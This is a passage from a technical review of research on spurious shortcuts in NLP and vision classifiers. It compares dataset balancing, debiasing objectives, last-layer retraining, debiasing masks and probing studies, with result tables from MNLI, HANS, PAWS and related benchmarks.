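They used four datasets with labelled groups: MNLI with Sagawa and colleagues' negation groups, photographs of celebrities in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and online comments in which the mention of an identity is a shortcut for toxicity. One balancing method discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. The other keeps all the data but draws examples so that each group appears equally often. The table gives accuracy on the worst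 group:

| Method | MNLI | Average of the other three (calculated) | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 75.5 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.5 | 76.3 | 74 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 69.6 | 81.3 | 33 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 68.9 | 82.2 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 81.3 | 39 |

On the three datasets other than MNLI, discarding data did as well as group DRO and took about an eighth of the time per pass. The smallest group of bird images has 56 members, so the balanced training set contains only 224 of the 4,795 images. Training on it still gave the best worst-group accuracy of any method on that dataset.

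The exception is MNLI, the dataset used in most research on language shortcuts. Group DRO beat the better balancing method there by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the negation shortcut is too mild for balancing to help much. Only 7% of the training examples contain one of the four negation words, so a model has to learn much of the task anyway. Equalising the six groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 examples, and the loss of data cancels most of the benefit. Equal sampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has seen only part of the larger groups by then.

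These results also limit the equivalence between weighting and resampling described at the start. The two have the same average gradient, but a network that can fit every training example may end up in the same place whatever the weights. This has been proved for linear classifiers on separable data. Without regularisation, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which positive weights don't move but removing examples can. The networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues trained them without early stopping or strong penalties on large weights, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with equal sampling, by 10.3 with group DRO and by only 1.5 with discarding.

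These approaches still require knowing the shortcut. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose settings for every method in the table. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the three methods that use group labels in training lost between 10 and 17 points. Just Train Twice did no better than ordinary training on MNLI, although Liu and colleagues had reported gains there.

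Adversarial filtering doesn't need group labels. It trains a model on part of the data and discards the examples that the model finds easy, on the assumption that easy examples contain shortcuts. The evidence on HANS is discouraging. Wu et al. cite a score of 59.6% for a large RoBERTa trained on SNLI after filtering with AFLite, one such algorithm. Their own smaller RoBERTa, trained on all of SNLI, scored 65.3%. Because the two scores come from different papers, we can't conclude that filtering did harm, but we also have no sign from them that it helped. Earlier, He et al. also got poor results when they tried removing every example that a bias-only model gets right.

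### Can a dataset be balanced completely?

Several well-known benchmarks were built with adversarial filtering, but better models solved them, usually within a year or two. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the score on SWAG, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, rose from 59% at release to 86%. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSwag, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. The paper describes an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models find subtler cues.

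High scores alone don't show that the larger models used shortcuts, since they may also have been better at the tasks. The stronger part of the paper is an argument that balancing has no natural stopping point. It begins with four training sentences for judging sentiment:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

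Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word is a shortcut. Balancing single words is still not enough, because a model can get every sentence right by memorising word pairs. If it has learnt that "very good" is always positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

The next step would be to balance word pairs, so that "very good" is positive and negative equally often. In a dataset of two-word sentences, this would mean adding "very good" with a negative label, which is false. Longer sentences can be balanced with correct labels, since "not very good" contains the pair and is negative, but then a model can memorise groups of three words. Balancing longer and longer groups eventually starts to remove the task itself. If this continues up to the length of the longest text, every text is equally likely to have each label, and there is nothing left to learn from the data.

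Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing can remove all the shortcuts while keeping enough of the task. Balancing doesn't have to achieve this to be useful, and they acknowledge that partial balancing can improve generalisation. However, their argument does rule out a dataset so clean that the choice of training method no longer matters.

They also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so a reader needs default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A dataset balanced to make gifts equally likely to please and to disappoint would teach a model not to assume this. The objection is stronger for questions about everyday situations than for NLI, where the premise is supposed to determine the answer. Even in NLI, though, high word overlap is evidence of entailment.

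Instead of further balancing, they recommend providing richer contexts, letting models abstain or ask when the context is insufficient, and relying less on large task-specific training sets.

### When the shortcut is always right

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, draw the more radical conclusion from the same argument that if subtle shortcuts survive in balanced data, balancing mainly makes them harder to study. For evaluation, they propose removing the counterexamples from the training set, keeping only counterexamples in the test set, and seeing which models and methods still perform well. They don't recommend deliberately collecting biased data.

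In one version, they group examples by their internal representations in a trained RoBERTa. Within each group, the examples that don't have the group's most common label count as counterexamples. This takes no knowledge of any particular shortcut. The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa on the counterexamples in the test data:

| Dataset | All training data | Random subset of equal size | Counterexamples removed |
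|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.9 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Quora | 73.5 | 71.8 | 31.3 |
| WANLI | 60.2 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| Adversarial NLI | 44.3 | 44.2 | 12.3 |

WANLI and Adversarial NLI are datasets designed to limit such shortcuts. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI's training set leaves 79% of the data but lowers accuracy by 21 points, while training on a random subset of the same size doesn't lower it at all. On the Quora data, the model does much worse than guessing between the two labels, so it must be following the wrong cues. Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell far less, for example from 90.4% to 88.4% on MNLI.

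Part of the drop may have other causes. An example with a wrong label is likely to disagree with its group, so both the removed examples and the test examples probably include annotation errors. The procedure also removes the training examples most similar to the test examples.

Reif and Schwartz then applied standard debiasing methods to these training sets and found little or no gain. For methods that reweight examples, the reason is simple. In the toy example with ten hypotheses containing "not", suppose that all ten are contradictions. With any positive weights *w*ᵢ, the gradient is

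Σ*w*ᵢ(*p* − 1) / Σ*w*ᵢ = *p* − 1

The weights cancel out, so training pushes *p* towards 1 whatever they are. The same holds for any model. A rule that predicts every training label correctly has no loss on any example, weighted or not. Correct reasoning about the two sentences also has no loss, and a model will tend to find whichever is easier.

A product of experts has the same limit, as He and colleagues showed with their planted word. Gradient reversal avoided it in Belinkov and colleagues' artificial test, but only because the researchers specified that the cue was in the hypothesis. When the training data contains no counterexamples, researchers have to either supply the missing information about the cue themselves or add new data that provides it.

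When Reif and Schwartz put some counterexamples back into the training set, a small number raised accuracy considerably, but further gains took much larger quantities. This suggests that their proposal is best used with a few counterexamples left in, to test how efficiently a method learns from them. With none, a model has to make a distinction that the training data doesn't contain. Reif and Schwartz accept that a small number could be left in, and say that they removed them all to make the test as hard as possible.

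### Cost, prior knowledge and reach

The approaches differ in what they demand of the researcher:

| Approach | Extra work | What the researcher has to know | New sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating counterexamples | almost none | a rule that finds them | no |
| Discarding down to equal groups | none, and training is faster | the group of every example | no |
| Generating and filtering | about 59 hours on an A100 processor per dataset | a list of suspect features | yes |
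| Rewriting with a ready-made model | about 30 hours on a consumer graphics card for MNLI | a list of suspect features | yes, close to the originals |
| Writing or checking pairs by hand | five judgements per pair for PAWS | how to construct a counterexample | yes |
| Product of experts | training a bias-only model | where the shortcut lies, or how simple it is | no |

Generating and rewriting the data takes hours but only has to be done once. Anyone can then train any model on the new dataset as usual, whereas a product of experts has to be set up again for each main model. Wu and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa on their data without further changes, and its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.7% on HANS but by only 0.3 points on MNLI-hard. Guo and colleagues saw a similar rise on HANS, from 77.5% to 80.3%. In both papers, the ordinary large RoBERTa did better on HANS than BERT did with new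 data and a product of experts combined, so choosing a stronger model helped more than either kind of debiasing.

Changing the data requires at least as much prior knowledge as model-based debiasing. The feature lists in both papers consist of shortcuts that earlier research had described, which Guo and colleagues name as a limitation. Using a weak model in place of a bias-only model requires less knowledge, because the only assumption is that the shortcut is simple. However, the lists cover many words at once, and correcting for one feature can help against another shortcut. When Guo and colleagues stopped correcting for the hypothesis-only prediction, HANS accuracy fell by 4.4 points, compared with 2.5 points when they stopped correcting for word overlap, the shortcut that HANS was built to expose.

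How much new data helps depends on whether it contains the distinction the model missed. Rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS only from 35.8% to 42.3%, far less than adding PAWS training pairs did. Filling gaps with new words can change how often word overlap occurs with each label, but it rarely produces two questions with the same words in a different order and different meanings.

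## What does a debiased model still rely on?

A model debiased against word overlap can score higher on HANS and still rely on shortcuts. It may still detect overlap but rely on it less, or it may have switched to another shortcut that HANS doesn't test. To tell these cases apart, researchers have looked for the shortcut in the models' internal representations. They have also trained models on data with a second shortcut that the debiasing method doesn't target.

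### Is word overlap still in the representation?

BERT turns each pair of sentences into a vector, a list of numbers from which its final layer predicts the label. To measure what information this vector holds, Mendelson and Belinkov took it from trained models and trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to predict from it whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the pairs had this property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

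Mendelson and Belinkov measured description length as well as the probe's accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show how easily the information can be extracted. Description length is the number of bits it takes to send the answers to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose the probe reaches 90% accuracy on the vectors of two models, but needs 100 examples for one and 10,000 for the other. Both sets of vectors contain the information, but it is much easier to extract from the first.

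The sender transmits a first small block of answers at one bit each, the cost of a coin flip. Sender and receiver then both train the probe on that block. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predictions, at a cost of −log₂ *p* bits for an answer to which the probe gave probability *p*. An answer with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short message. With two possible answers,

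compression = number of answers / description length in bits

A compression of 1 means the vectors don't help, and a compression of 4 means each answer takes a quarter of a bit to encode on average.

The table shows results for models trained on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS examples whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but is not entailed by it.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS counterexamples |
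|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | not tested |
| Pretrained BERT, not yet trained on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4 | not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 91.7 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 92.6 | 67.4 ± 9.7 |
| Product of experts, small network as weak model | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 90.9 | 63.5 ± 5.5 |
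| Debiased focal loss, small network as weak model | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 93.6 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |
| Confidence regularisation, BERT trained on a subset as weak model | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 92.3 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |

Overlap was easier to extract from every debiased MNLI model than from ordinary BERT. With a product of experts built on overlap features, accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 38.9% to 65.3%, while compression rose from 3.2 to 4.0. For the 18,542 MNLI pairs in the probe's training set, this higher compression would shorten the message from about 5,800 bits to 4,600. Compression also rose as Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising the exponent *γ* of the focal loss from 1 to 4.

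The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On SNLI, confidence regularisation lowered the compression of overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and still improved accuracy on the HANS counterexamples from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, where the probe looked for negative words in the claim, a product of experts raised compression only from 2.97 to 3.00, which is less than the variation between runs.

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that, in general, the harder one pushes a model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the shortcut it encodes. They support this with seven correlations between robustness and compression, six of them positive. But each correlation is computed from only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. The results show fairly clearly that debiasing methods don't remove the shortcut from the representation, but it is less certain that they reliably strengthen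 it.

A model may need information about a shortcut to correct for it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with a second planted token, the main model learnt to predict against the first token, which required detecting it. Some shortcut features, such as negation, are also part of the task. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that a more extractable shortcut isn't necessarily bad. They also probed the debiased models for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, and found little change from ordinary BERT, so debiasing doesn't seem to make all information easier to extract.

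Ravichander and colleagues object that a probe doesn't necessarily show which information a model uses. BERT's final layer multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If a number's weight is zero, that number can't affect the answer, however clearly it encodes word overlap. The probe can still use that number because it learns separate weights to predict overlap. A debiased model can therefore represent overlap more clearly while relying on it less, so the two columns of results are compatible.

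### Retraining only the final layer

If the final layer can ignore a shortcut that is still present, an ordinary model might already contain the useful features but weight them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its final layer with one trained on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally frequent. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the new layer could only reweight existing features.

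On MNLI, with the negation groups of Sagawa and colleagues, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 74.7% and lowered average accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.1%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels, reached 77.7% on the worst group. Reweighting the existing features therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit. On three other datasets, the new layer did about as well as group DRO:

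| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New final layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | negation | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Birds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photographs | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Online comments | mention of an identity | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

A further experiment with the bird images shows that an ordinary network can learn much about birds that it doesn't use when classifying them. When 95% of the training images had a matching background, the network scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. When every training image had a matching background, it scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the shortcut had hardly interfered with learning about birds. All of these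 networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which presumably helped.

To test the idea without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A new final layer still predicted the label well when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1. With 1% of counterexamples in the training data, the features for all three kinds of object were good enough for a new final layer to nearly match a network trained without the top half.

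This qualifies the finding that debiasing objectives fail when the training data contains no counterexamples. The representation may still contain the information the model needs, and a small balanced set from another source can then make it usable. But someone has to know the shortcut and label the groups in that set. Because the set also supplies the counterexamples, the method depends as much on new data as on a new training procedure.

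Reweighting also can't separate features that the network has merged. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. The new final layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, and gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Some of the discarded features responded to patches, and some of the kept features responded to lesions. Other kept features responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

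This part of the evidence relies on heat maps of selected images, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate. They also had to paste patches onto malignant images to balance the groups. After retraining, the network correctly classified 95.8% of benign and 98.6% of malignant images with a patch, but only 77.7% of benign and 85.8% of malignant images without one. It may have learnt a new shortcut, distinguishing real patches from pasted ones.

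### Removing weights instead of retraining them

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) changed more of the network, but still without retraining any weights. They froze a BERT model already trained on MNLI and gave each weight a score. They then trained only the scores, using a debiasing loss and a weak model, and set a weight to zero whenever its score fell below a threshold. The result is a mask, a list of weights to switch off. Masks take little storage, so one model can have several and switch between them, or back to its original behaviour, at test time.

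With a weak model trained on 2,000 examples, the mask raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7%. Retraining BERT with the same kind of debiasing loss reached 67.1%, and a mask learnt with the ordinary loss reached 64.2%. About a third of the mask's gain therefore came from removing weights and the rest from the debiasing loss. On FEVER-Symmetric, the better of two masks gained less than one point, and the other lost slightly. The scores are averages of five runs with no reported spread, so the mask's lead over retraining on HANS may be due to chance.

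Meissner and colleagues assume that certain weights produce the biased behaviour and that removing them removes it. If so, the remaining weights must already have contained a better way of doing the task. The result doesn't establish this, because learning which weights to switch off is itself a powerful form of training. As Meissner and colleagues mention, earlier researchers had learnt masks for a pretrained model that had never seen the task and achieved accuracy similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning. If masking can teach a model a whole task, it can presumably also create new features. Training a new final layer is a cleaner test, since that layer can only combine existing features.

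The masks removed more weights from early layers than from late ones, and more from the attention modules, which combine information from different words. This could mean that the early layers hold the shortcut. Meissner and colleagues also suggest that the masks may have removed fewer weights from the late layers because those layers matter more for the task, so removing weights there lowers accuracy more.

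Entailed MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are counterexamples to the negation shortcut. Ordinary BERT got 78.5% of these right. The two masks that improved results on HANS lowered this to 75.6% and 74.0%, and the corresponding retrained models scored 74.8% and 72.4%. Correcting one shortcut could have made BERT rely more on another. The model could also have become less likely to predict entailment, which would lower its accuracy on this test even if negation had no effect on its predictions, because every pair is entailed. Separating the two explanations requires data in which the researcher controls every shortcut.

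### One targeted shortcut and one hidden shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues built six datasets, each containing a feature that determines the correct label, a targeted shortcut that the debiasing method acts on, and a hidden shortcut that it doesn't. The three are independent, so the researchers could measure the influence of each separately.

In the lexical inference task, the model must tell synonyms from antonyms in sentence pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The targeted shortcut replaces "hate" with "like" in some entailed pairs and with "love" in some non-entailed pairs. The hidden shortcut adds "What we think" or "What we believe" to the start of both sentences. The openings match in entailed pairs and differ in non-entailed ones. Some pairs contain neither shortcut.

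Two more tasks are in English. In one, the model must decide whether a statement with several "and"s and "or"s is true, given a list of people. In the other, it must work out who "he" is in sentences such as "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders". The last three tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences. The model must compare the first numbers, compare the sums of the first five numbers, or decide whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. In these three tasks, the targeted shortcut is an added symbol, and the hidden one is a number that appears in the same position in both sequences.

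Reliance on a shortcut is the proportion of predictions that agree with it. A value of 0.5 means that the shortcut has no influence, 1 means that the model always follows it, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to predict the opposite. Ordinary BERT relied heavily on the targeted shortcut, with values between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts brought this down to between 0.47 and 0.50 on every task, which on the usual test would count as complete success. Reliance on the hidden shortcut changed as follows:

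| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing first numbers | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Comparing sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Divisibility | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Pronouns | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

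In lexical inference, product of experts cut reliance on the targeted shortcut from 0.902 to 0.495 but raised reliance on the hidden one from 0.750 to 1.000. The debiased model would get practically every counterexample to the hidden shortcut wrong. Its accuracy on pairs with neither shortcut rose from 67.6% to 70.1%. A researcher who tested only for the targeted shortcut would see a large improvement and miss the increased reliance on the hidden one.

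The gradient explains why this happens. Suppose there are two labels, the main model gives them equal probability, and the bias-only model gives the label indicated by "like" or "love" a probability of 0.95. With a product of experts, the gradient on the correct label's logit is −0.05 for a pair that follows the targeted shortcut and −0.5 for a pair without it, so each pair without it has ten times as much influence. Because the two shortcuts are independent, the hidden shortcut is as common and reliable among those pairs as in the rest of the data.

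The derivation of the product leads to the same result, because the main model should learn the prediction from everything except the known shortcut, including any shortcut the researcher didn't know about. Nothing in the objective favours the task over a second shortcut, so the main model tends to learn whichever is easier. When BERT could easily learn the task, as with comparing the first numbers, reliance on the hidden shortcut rose only a little. It rose to 0.99 or more with both methods in the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where BERT did no better than guessing on unbiased examples.

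### Exceptions and tasks that stayed out of reach

Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing against the targeted shortcut consistently increases reliance on the hidden one. But in their own results, confidence regularisation lowered reliance on the hidden shortcut in three of the six tasks: comparing sums, logical inference (by only 0.01) and pronouns.

Confidence regularisation, which gives the main model uncertain targets on examples with the targeted shortcut, probably makes the model learn less more than it helps it learn the right thing. In the pronoun task, the model's accuracy on unbiased examples was 49.8%, and its reliance on the targeted shortcut was still 0.683. In the task of comparing first numbers, which BERT can learn, accuracy on unbiased examples fell from 94.5% to 85.5%. In lexical inference, the method overcorrected, reducing reliance on the targeted shortcut to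 0.418.

Product of experts and reweighting also differ more than you would expect from their similar gradients. When the task was comparing sums, reweighting raised reliance on the hidden shortcut to 0.904, while product of experts left it almost unchanged at 0.627. Unbiased accuracy was about 80% with both methods. A single experiment on one type of shortcut therefore can't show how far a method will shift a model towards another type.

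A second experiment left out the hidden shortcut to find out whether a model would learn the task once debiasing had dealt with the only shortcut available. The table gives accuracy on examples without that shortcut:

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing first numbers | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Comparing sums | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
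| Divisibility | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Pronouns | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Debiasing clearly helped only with comparing first numbers. In the divisibility and pronoun tasks, every method stayed at or near chance. On the other tasks, debiasing mostly lowered accuracy, and product of experts lowered it by 15 points for comparing sums. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing works when a model could do the task but uses a shortcut instead, and that it can't be expected to teach a model a task it can't do.

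Ravichander and colleagues also used description length to measure how hard each task is to learn. Encoding the answers to the divisibility task took 16,426 bits for the 16,417 pairs in its test set, or about one bit per answer. The inputs therefore did not help predict the answers. For comparing first numbers, encoding took about a quarter of a bit per answer.

The measure is less informative for the English tasks, where the researchers computed it on only 476 examples each. The logical inference answers took 477 bits, so the inputs again didn't help, yet BERT reached 99.9% accuracy after training on 20,000 examples. A task can therefore look impossible with a few hundred examples and easy with many more. The pronoun task had only 2,080 training pairs, so its result may reflect the amount of data as much as BERT's ability. More pairs might not help with divisibility either, but the experiment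 used 5,000, so we can't tell whether a larger number would.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. When Ravichander and colleagues added label noise to the lexical inference data, models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted shortcut, while models trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one. Discarding every example with the targeted shortcut led to the greatest reliance on the hidden one. More data made reweighting and product of experts better at ignoring the targeted shortcut.

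Results on the three English tasks were broadly similar with DeBERTa-large, which is larger and newer than BERT. The main limitation is that the researchers planted both shortcuts and made them easy to learn. Natural datasets can have many weaker shortcuts, some of them related, and a weak model that isn't designed to capture one particular shortcut could capture several at once.

### Methods aimed at one shortcut, tested on others

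The effect on natural data is smaller. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on MNLI with bias-only models for three shortcuts: word overlap, the hypothesis alone, and the lengths of the two sentences. They then ran each debiased model on a range of adversarial tests, including tests for shortcuts it wasn't trained to avoid.

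The table gives the median of three runs for product of experts. "Surface cues" are MNLI pairs in which words in the hypothesis point to the wrong label, and "misleading words" are pairs that mislead a simple classifier based on the words of both sentences. "Swapped sentences" tests whether the model still labels a contradiction correctly when the premise and hypothesis are swapped.

| Test | Ordinary | Aimed at overlap | Aimed at hypothesis | Aimed at length |
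|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Surface cues | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Unusual length | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| Average of four other datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 |

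The model debiased against overlap gained 7.2 points on HANS but lost accuracy on five of the other six adversarial tests. Most of these losses are about one point or less. The largest, 3.8 points on surface cues, comes from a test with only about 370 pairs, where sampling error alone is over 2 points. The losses are consistent with the model partly switching from overlap to cues in the hypothesis, but the evidence is much weaker than in the planted datasets.

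The model debiased against length lost 4.3 points on HANS, and a reweighted version lost 6.9. Here the shift is in the opposite direction, towards reliance on overlap, although HANS scores also vary considerably from run to run. For cues in the hypothesis, only reweighting improved scores on the tests for that shortcut. Product of experts slightly lowered accuracy on both SNLI-hard and surface cues, although Liu and colleagues state that each method improved scores on the tests for its own shortcut.

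Targeting all three shortcuts at once gave lower scores on HANS than ordinary BERT. Multiplying the predictions of the three bias-only models gave 61.5% on HANS and the worst average on the other datasets. Multiplying the three weights instead gave 54.6% on HANS. One possible reason is that the product counts some evidence twice, since a hypothesis-only model can also detect the length of the hypothesis. As in the mixed-capacity ensemble, two models that detect the same cue make the product overconfident. Here the main model can correct this only by learning to predict against the cue.

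Training three separate debiased models and combining them at test time worked better, reaching 72.5% on HANS. The combination matched or beat ordinary BERT on every other row of the table except misleading words, where it scored half a point lower. But combining models often improves accuracy by itself, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models. Running three models also takes three times as much computation at test time.

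### The opposite cue in pairs with few shared words

A method can also correct a shortcut at one extreme, such as high word overlap, and leave it uncorrected at the other. HANS contains only pairs with complete overlap. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) studied pairs that share few words, such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside". They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on all of SNLI, grouping the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

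The last column below gives *d*′, calculated as in the PAWS analysis. *d*′ estimates how well a model separates two classes, regardless of the model's threshold.

| Share of words in the premise | Entailed pairs | Other pairs | *d*′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 1.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 2.4 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 2.1 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 2.0 |
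| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 2.0 |
| Over 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 2.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 2.0 |

When the premise and hypothesis had very little word overlap, BERT was right on 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias, and RoBERTa also showed it, with 96.0% and 68.6%. The more familiar error, predicting entailment because the words overlap, occurred almost only when overlap was complete. When a fairly long hypothesis had just one word that was not in the premise, BERT was right on most pairs of both kinds. HANS contains only pairs with complete overlap, so it covers a small part of the range.

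The *d*′ values show that BERT separated the two classes about equally well in every row from no overlap up to 80%, but its tendency to predict entailment decreased along with the overlap. This suggests that BERT doesn't miss entailed pairs with few shared words mainly because they are harder and take more knowledge of the world to recognise. Some of the decrease is reasonable, because low overlap is evidence against entailment. Overlap becomes a shortcut when it outweighs the meaning of the sentences in BERT's predictions.

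Rajaee and colleagues also tested whether this bias comes from pretraining. Before any training on NLI, they had BERT fill a gap between the two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed pairs right, so its predictions did not strongly favor either label. After few-shot training with a sample size of 32, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%. Choosing training samples with a balanced mix of overlap levels changed them to 82.2% and 21.5%, a smaller gap, but the results varied widely between runs.

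The untrained model was right on only 42% of MNLI, so it was too weak at the task to show much bias. Still, the result is consistent with the probe, which extracted overlap much more easily after ordinary training on MNLI than before. Most of the reliance on overlap seems to come from training on the task, and it develops very quickly.

Three debiasing methods left the reverse bias almost unchanged. One was a product of experts with a small network as the weak model. Another trained BERT for 20 passes through the data instead of three. The third, the forgettable-examples method, gave a trained BERT a second round of training on the examples that a bag-of-words model never learnt, or learnt only once and then forgot. All three improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with complete overlap. On pairs with little or no overlap, they did about as well as ordinary BERT.

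The forgettable-examples method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 63.9% to 73.8%. Its second round of training included 782 non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap, which are the kind of counterexample HANS tests. When Rajaee and colleagues removed these pairs, accuracy was still 71.7%. When they removed all 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, it was 72.3%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other examples.

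The second round may have made BERT less likely to predict entailment in general. Its accuracy on entailed HANS pairs fell from 98.5% to 91.8%, while its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 29.3% to 55.9%. With product of experts, the same two accuracies changed to 71.6% and 62.2%. A general shift like this corrects errors on pairs with complete overlap, where the model predicts entailment too often, but not errors on pairs with the least overlap, where it predicts entailment too rarely.

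## Do these methods help with large language models and the benchmarks that score them?

Nearly every method so far assumes that the researcher trains the model on the benchmark's own training set. Large language models (LLMs) are different because a developer trains them on huge amounts of text and then post-trains them to follow instructions, and an evaluator usually gives them the test questions without first training them on the benchmark. The evaluator also can't normally change the training objective, because the developer has finished training and may not release the weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model therefore can't use a product of experts, but the developer can, and so can anyone who fine-tunes an open model.

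### Pre-training and a few hundred counterexamples

Larger models with more pre-training rely less on some shortcuts even without debiasing. To find out why, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five models for 20 passes through MNLI or the Quora question pairs. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five runs.

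| Model | Pre-training text | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random initial weights | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

RoBERTa-large again beat every debiased BERT on HANS. But no model scored above 43% on PAWS, far below the roughly 69% from always answering "not a paraphrase".

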